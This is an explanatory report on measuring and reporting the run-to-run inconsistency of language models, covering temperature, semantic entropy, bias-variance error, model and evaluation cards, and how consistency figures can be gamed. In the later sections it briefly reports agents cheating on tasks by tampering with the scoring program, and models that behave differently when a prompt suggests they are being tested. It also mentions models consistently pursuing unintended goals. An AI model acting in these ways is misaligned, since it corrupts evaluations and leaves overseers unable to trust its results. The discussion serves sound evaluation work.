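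Lowering the temperature makes runs agree more, but it doesn't give the model new information. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched.

| Model | Temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Average accuracy | Consistent answers that were right |
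|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 42.8% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.3 | 43% | 10% | 59.0% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 61.6% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 64.5% | 73% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1.0 | 69% | 29% | 67.9% | 71% |

Lowering the temperature of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the shares of questions with consistently right and consistently wrong answers by 15 percentage points each, but raised average accuracy by only about 3 points. Agreement was also weaker evidence of a right answer at the lower temperature, where 73% of consistent answers were right, compared with 86% at 1.0. Anyone who uses disagreement as a warning should therefore leave the temperature at or near 1.

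Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can have a similar effect. At temperature 0.3, the Instruct version of Llama was consistent on 79% of questions and the base version on 53%, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. At temperature 1.0, the accuracy gap was much larger, so post-training did more than remove variation. This comparison can't show whether post-training added knowledge or made the model better at following the answer format. Ding suggests that post-training may also have made GPT-4.1 more consistent without making it more accurate, but did not test this.

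Mixtral was consistent on 98% of questions, and its consistent answers were right 71% of the time, barely more often than its answers overall. When almost every question passes a consistency check, passing is very weak evidence that an answer is correct.

### Causes that look alike

A seven-to-three split between two answers can have several causes, and its entropy is the same whatever the cause. An evaluator can try to tell the causes apart by changing one thing and running the question again.

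| Cause | Example | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The birth year of an obscure painter | Add a reliable source to the prompt | Runs converge on the source's answer |
| Ambiguous question | "What is the population of Cambridge?" | Specify England in one version and Massachusetts in another | Runs agree within each version |
| Several acceptable answers | "Recommend an introduction to statistics" | Have an expert rate each answer separately | The different answers all pass |
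| Near-tie between options | A cheap slow flight or an expensive fast one | Add a fact that clearly favours one flight, then one that favours the other | Runs follow the added fact each time |
| Unsettled policy | A borderline request that the model sometimes refuses | State the rule in the system prompt | Runs follow the rule |

Published results support two of these checks. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of their questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The other check concerns questions with several acceptable answers. In a customer-feedback experiment by Bagal and colleagues, a fixed set of themes sharply reduced theme churn. Splitting the records into ten batches without fixed themes did not reduce it at all, so the reduction came from the fixed themes rather than the smaller batches.

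The evaluator should first check that the answers were grouped correctly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched. The model answered "1998" in some runs and "1 October 1998" in others. Their method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

The checks can't always isolate a single cause. A source document, for example, may both supply missing knowledge and clarify which Cambridge the user meant. Every check also changes the prompt, and new wording alone can shift the answers, so it helps to run a rewording that keeps the meaning the same for comparison.

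A drop in disagreement after a clarification is also stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. Suppose six of ten runs agree on the original question and all ten agree after a clarification. If the clarification had no effect, the four dissenting answers would all fall in the original batch about 4% of the time. With 20 runs of each version and the same proportions, that chance drops to 0.2%.

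### Agreement compared with stated confidence

An evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is. Ding compared three signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and the model's average rating of its own confidence had a correlation of 0.21. P(True), the probability that the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true, had a correlation of 0.19. The intervals overlap too much to rank the three. Ding's software could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and three of 50 on AIME.

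Farquhar and colleagues found a clearer advantage for semantic entropy over P(True). Semantic entropy ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 70% for P(True). P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

Combining the three signals may help. In Ding's GPQA test, an average of their rankings matched actual success rates more closely than any single signal did. But all three come from the same model, so one misconception can produce unanimous answers, high stated confidence and a high P(True).

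### Systematic and variable error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, the systematic part that remains after averaging over many runs, and variance, which comes from differences between runs. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, and they calculate it in several ways that give similar results. The version based on squared errors needs only the share of runs that choose each option.

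In the battery problem, the model chose the correct option D on seven runs and B on three. The bias² is (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3² = 0.18 and the variance is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so 70% of the error comes from variance. If the model had chosen B nine times and D once, the bias² would be 1.62 and the variance 0.18, so only 10% of the error would come from variance. A majority vote would correct the error in the first case but give the wrong answer almost every time in the second.

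When each question has only one tempting wrong answer, this measure is the probability that a second run is right, given that the first was wrong.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, the share of the error that varied between runs grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, this share fell with model size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. Averaging several runs reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs and left the bias unchanged.

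On GPQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU, each run also received different worked examples in its prompt, so some of the variance on those tests comes from sensitivity to the input rather than run-to-run inconsistency.

Systematic and variable errors call for different safety measures. A model with a large systematic error fails in the same way each time, as it would if it consistently pursued a goal its developers didn't intend. Testers can reproduce such a failure once they find it, but rerunning the model or voting across runs won't remove it. Variable failures, which are more like industrial accidents, are harder to reproduce and easy to miss in a few tests, but comparing several runs can catch many of them. The comparison has to happen before the model acts, because an agent usually can't reverse a payment or recover a deleted file.

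Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion drew strong criticism. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a broken model would count as highly coherent if it always gave the same output. In replies, members of the research team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name and that they had overstated some implications for alignment, but they maintained that the link between task length and variable error was robust.

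*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions why longer reasoning goes with more variation between runs. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the original paper also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, and the longer runs still varied more. The critique suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern could come from the questions and would be weak evidence about the models.

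The variable share of error also doesn't measure how much error there is. Suppose one model has a total error of 40, 75% of it variable, and another has a total error of 8, 25% of it variable. The first model's failures look more like accidents, but it has more systematic error (10 versus 6). Safety evaluations need to report both parts as amounts, and even a small systematic part can matter if it involves a dangerous goal.

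### When to abstain or ask a person

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as a possible safety gate, which would hold back an answer when the runs disagree about its meaning. Setting such a gate requires the error rate at each level of agreement, measured on questions with known answers from the same kind of work, with the same model and settings. If a person can reliably correct the answer, review is worthwhile when

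P(wrong, given this level of agreement) × cost of an error > cost of review

If an error costs $100 and a review costs $10, a person should check every answer that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. By the GPQA figures above, that would include the answers with at least 80% agreement.

The value of a gate depends heavily on the model, as the nine-out-of-ten rule used by Pinhanez and colleagues shows. With Llama 3 8B Instruct at temperature 1, the rule would hold back half the questions, and 14% of the remaining answers would be wrong, compared with an average error rate of 38%. With Mixtral, it would hold back 2% of the questions, and 29% of the remaining answers would be wrong.

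Some disagreements deserve review without any calculation. If the advice to a patient is to rest at home in nine runs and to call an ambulance in one, the one may be right, and ignoring it could be fatal. Disagreements between proposed irreversible actions also deserve review.

The response to disagreement should also fit its cause. If the model lacks knowledge, it needs a source or should say that it doesn't know. If the question is ambiguous, the model should ask a clarifying question, and if two options are nearly tied, it should present both. If the model applies a policy inconsistently, the developer has to decide what the rule is, because reviewing single answers won't solve the problem.

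Passing uncertain questions to a more expensive model does not always improve accuracy. In Ding's simulation, a system that did this got at most 36% of answers right, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1 mini alone, because the full GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini. Agreement between runs was more useful for saving money, since stopping once the runs reached a consensus cut the average number of runs from 50 to about 20 with the same error rate.

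Agreement between runs can't prove that an answer is true. A hundred identical answers may reflect knowledge, a widespread misconception, a bias toward the first option or a consistent tendency to mislead. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the model, such as a source document, a working test or an expert's judgement. Reviewers who check only disagreements will miss the unanimous errors, so they should also check a random sample of unanimous answers.

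## What a model card or evaluation report should state

Most people who choose or supervise a language model can't run it hundreds of times, so they rely on an evaluator's report or on a *model card*, a public summary of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They asked developers to explain how they estimated the variation in each metric, and gave an average of five runs as an example. But most later guidance leaves repeated runs to the developer's discretion.

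### What the guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant drafts in 2026, both for voluntary use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first, AI 800-2, in January. The draft is aimed mainly at technical staff who evaluate AI systems at developers, deployers and third parties. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it treats the number of trials per item as one setting among many, mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic part of the protocol and to recommend reporting each task's variance across runs.

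The second draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), sets out eight top-level fields for documenting a model and requires only the one that identifies it. A more detailed default version of the template recommends evaluation results and has an optional field for their stability and reproducibility, which may contain confidence intervals. There is no field for the number of runs per item. A card could therefore conform to the template with one score from one run, or with no score at all.

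Anyone may, however, make the template stricter by writing a *profile*, an extension that makes optional fields compulsory and adds new ones. A health regulator, for example, could require the stability field and add entries for runs per item and agreement between runs. NIST intends to submit the finished draft to the international standards process, so such a profile may be the easiest way to establish a common format.

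The most explicit official advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends running several trials per item, documenting the number of trials, the sampling settings and how the trials were combined into a score, and reporting standard errors or intervals. It sets no minimum number of trials and advises evaluators to balance the number against their budget. It also excludes tests of refusals and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, where a single run is most misleading because the failures that matter are often rare.

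The same document notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A reproducible average guarantees users little, because many individual answers can still change between runs.

Guidelines for researchers go further in some respects. The medical checklist MI-CLEAR-LLM, which Park and colleagues published in 2024, asks authors how they handled randomness, including how many times they posed each question. Lin's checklist for psychology covers the model version, query dates, settings and raw outputs, as well as the intraclass correlation (ICC) of repeated answers. Lin requires test-retest evidence for any claim about a model's own behaviour, and also for a model used only as a research tool if researchers will use it repeatedly. Deployed models are used repeatedly too, so by the same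 principle the requirement should apply to all of them.

### What a published comparison leaves open

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site for its own test results. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The front page lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, without intervals. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times.

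A reader needs the number of runs to judge whether Astra cheats less than Sol. Five runs on each of 25 scenarios would make 125, and scores could then change only in steps of 0.8 points. Sol's score of 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8, so at least some scenarios must have had more than five runs. If each scenario had three variants with five runs each, there would be 375 runs, and Astra would have cheated in three and Sol in four. Their order would then depend on a single run. The real counts must differ somewhat, because 375 runs can't produce the 18.6% listed for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

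The 7.2-point gap between Astra and Neon is much too large for a single run to explain. Whether it would hold for new scenarios depends on how it is spread across the 25 tested. If Neon cheated slightly more often in every scenario, the 95% margin for the gap would be about ±3 points, again assuming 15 runs each. If the whole gap came from two scenarios in which Neon's cheating rate was 90 points higher, the margin would be about ±10 points, and another set of 25 scenarios might show no gap. A list of each model's 25 rates would show how the gap is spread. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but it could publish the rates under neutral labels without revealing the items.

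The tracker's scores for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a safeguard breaks in one attempt. Someone worried about attackers who retry would also need the chance that it breaks within 10 or 100 attempts, which can't be worked out from the average for one.

Developers' own tables can be harder to assess. The MMLU scores that Chandrahas reanalysed came from a table in Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, which did not disclose whether all the scores came from the same test software. Chandrahas found that some of the gaps between models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, were not statistically significant.

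### The evaluation card

Mustahsan and colleagues propose an *evaluation card* to accompany every published result for an AI agent. It has seven fields:

- the benchmark and its version
- the agent, including the model version, sampling settings and tools
- the number of runs and how the evaluator generated the seeds
- the results
- the difficulty level of the tasks
- the scoring rules
- known limitations, such as a small sample

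The results should include the accuracy with its 95% interval, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and the "between-query" standard error. For GPT-5 on Level 3 of the GAIA agent benchmark, a report would give an accuracy of 44.2% (28.1 to 60.4%), an ICC of 0.629 and a between-query standard error of about 7.8 percentage points.

This is much better than a bare score, but two of the three results are redundant because the interval just extends about two standard errors in each direction. The third is the ICC, which readers have to combine with the accuracy to work out how often the answers change. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend in their abstract that evaluators report the within-query variance, but their card has no field for it or for the dates of the runs.

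### A minimum set

The card below fills these gaps. Its benchmark, model and results are invented. The benchmark has 200 customer-service cases, and in each one an agent has to decide on a refund and pay it.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Model M, version of 15 October 2026; runs spread evenly over 2 to 8 November 2026 |
| Settings | Default sampling, medium reasoning effort, the same system prompt and tools as in deployment, a new session for each run |
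| Items and runs | 200 cases, 10 runs each, none excluded |
| Equivalence rule | Two runs match if both are correct or both are incorrect; a correct run pays the right amount to the right customer and changes nothing else |
| Judge | A program that compares the account records with an answer key; staff agreed with 99 of 100 sampled verdicts |
| Mean score | 81.0%; 95% interval 76.3 to 85.7% for new cases of this kind, 80.1 to 81.9% for these 200 cases |
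| Inconsistency | Two runs on the same case differ 8.9% of the time (within-item variance 0.044) |
| Changed outcomes | 50 of 200 cases (25%) were correct on some runs and incorrect on others; 130 were always correct and 20 never |
| Worst items | The 20 cases never handled correctly, 14 of which involve part-used vouchers |
| Serious failures | Refund paid to the wrong customer: 0 of 2,000 runs; 95% upper bound 1.5% for new cases on average, 26% for any one case |

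Of the 50 unstable cases, 20 were correct on nine runs, 10 on seven, 10 on five and 10 on two. All the mean and inconsistency figures can be calculated from these counts.

The card gives separate intervals for these 200 cases and for new cases. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends stating whether an accuracy figure describes the tested cases or new ones, along with the statistical model used and that model's assumptions.

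A reproducible score isn't enough. Based on the narrower interval, repeating all 2,000 runs would probably move the mean by about a point or less. The developer could fairly call that reproducible, even though a quarter of the cases changed outcome within the ten runs.

Under the equivalence rule, all incorrect refunds count as the same answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether two customers with the same claim receive the same amount should compare the amounts. This could lower the agreement on cases the agent gets wrong.

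Serious failures have their own row because an average would hide them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for the same reason. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

A card that compares two models should also report the difference between their scores on the same items, with an interval for that difference. The most useful addition is a file with one row for each run, listing the item, model, run number and score. Readers can use it to calculate the statistics they prefer, including any the developer left out. Chandrahas's software, *evalci*, reads this format and can convert the output of two common test programs to it.

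### What repetition costs

Ten runs per item cost ten times as much as one, and a single run of an agent can already be expensive. The International Network acknowledges that nobody has established which practices evaluators with small budgets should prioritize.

A rough estimate of overall inconsistency takes far fewer runs than measuring it for every item. On the invented benchmark, running each case twice would take 400 runs, and the outcome would differ on about 18 cases, putting the disagreement rate between about 5% and 14%. Running every case once and repeating a random 50 would take only 250 runs. If four of the 50 differed, the interval would be about 2% to 19%, still narrow enough to tell a nearly stable agent from an erratic one. Neither design would identify most of the benchmark's 50 unstable cases, so an evaluator who wants to find them would need more runs.

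Most of the other entries take almost no effort to report, because the evaluator already knows the version, dates, settings, scoring rule and number of runs. A card based on one run per item should state that the evaluator did not measure inconsistency, so that readers don't take the missing figure as a sign that the model's answers are consistent.

### Figures that readers misread

A higher ICC doesn't always mean fewer changed answers, as the GAIA results showed, and verbal labels for ICC values can hide this. Mustahsan and colleagues call values below 0.50 "poor" and values from 0.50 to 0.75 "moderate", so GPT-5 gets the better label on Level 3 although its runs disagreed more often than GPT-4o's. A card may include the ICC for specialists, but it should also include another measure of inconsistency and leave out the verbal label.

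The share of items that changed outcome is easier to understand but, like the total agreement rate, depends on the number of runs. In the invented example, it would be about 9% after two runs and was 25% after ten. The disagreement rate between two runs doesn't have this problem, and a report can state it without statistical terms, as "if the same case arrives twice, the outcome will differ about 9 times in 100."

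Readers may also mistake the 95% interval for the range over which the model's behaviour varies. Labelling each interval with what it covers, as in the card above, makes this less likely.

### Gaming a consistency figure

Once customers or regulators compare models on consistency, developers have a reason to improve the figure without improving the model. The simplest method is to lower the temperature for the test, if the model still accepts a temperature setting. Suppose each of the 200 cases then always produced its more frequent outcome, and the ten evenly split cases became five that always succeed and five that always fail. Disagreement would fall from 8.9% to zero and accuracy would rise slightly, from 81% to 82.5%. But the number of cases that the agent never handles correctly would rise from 20 to 35. At the original temperature, customers with one of those 15 cases could have succeeded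 by asking again.

Fixing the random seed would also produce a perfect consistency record without changing the model's probabilities. Storing answers and returning them whenever the system receives the same prompt would have the same effect. Padding the benchmark with 200 easy cases that the agent always handles correctly would halve the disagreement rate to 4.4% and raise accuracy to 90.5%.

Some of these measures are legitimate if customers also get them. A company may reasonably prefer an agent that always fails the same 35 cases, because it can route those cases to staff. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest tuning agents for consistency through better prompts or tools, even where accuracy stays the same. When answers are scored right or wrong, less variation at the same average accuracy means the agent gets some items right more often and others wrong more often. Readers can see this trade-off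 only if the card reports the share of items that are never correct next to the agreement figure.

The evaluator should also test at the settings customers receive, use a new seed for each run where the system accepts one, fix the test items and the number of runs in advance, and report every run. The report should always give accuracy beside consistency, since an agent that refuses every refund is perfectly consistent but wrong whenever a refund is due.

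### Tests at settings that differ from deployment

A developer may have good reasons to test under unusual conditions. The International Network describes *capability elicitation*, in which evaluators adjust prompts and settings to find out what a model can do. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs that result, but ordinary users may see very different behavior. Elicitation can also make the result less precise. The Network suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70 to 80% of the items and reporting results only on the rest. With 200 items, that would leave 40 to 60 for the final score and roughly double its margin of error.

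Deployment can also change a model's answers. The same open-weight model can behave differently at two hosting companies if one serves a compressed version or has a lower limit on input length. Safety filters around a model can block some answers, but the template by Amironesei and Dunietz covers only the model's architecture and parameters. A card based on it could describe the model accurately and still omit the filters that all customers encounter. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests they are being tested, and repeating that prompt would not reveal the difference.

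Developers cannot test every customer's configuration, but they can state the test settings next to the default ones and repeat a random subset of items at the defaults. If the two sets of results differ, the card should give both. A company that adds its own instructions, documents or tools still has to repeat the test on its own cases, because these additions can change both the average and the inconsistency.

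### Figures for developers, deployers and regulators

Developers most need the results for each item, because an item that is correct on nine runs out of ten needs different work from one that is never correct. A list of the worst items shows them where to begin. To decide whether a new version is better, they need the paired difference between versions on the same items. They also need to know how often the judge changes its verdict on the same stored answer, so that they don't try to fix variation that comes from the scoring.

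A deployer needs to predict results for new customers, so the wider interval for the mean matters more than the narrow one. The disagreement rate shows how often identical claims will get different treatment, and the list of worst items shows which ones to send to staff. How much inconsistency is acceptable depends on supervision. The Princeton researchers say an agent that is 90% accurate may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. A deployer who plans to let an agent act alone should also ask for the share of cases it got right on every run, which was 65% in the invented example.

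Regulators usually need the upper bound on serious failures, and the number of runs and attempts behind it, more than the average score. They also need evidence that the tested configuration is the one on sale, and the complete logs so that an independent evaluator can recalculate the figures. To compare developers, they would have to use the same items, scoring rule and number of runs for every developer, since a difference in any of these can change a consistency figure even if the model is the same.
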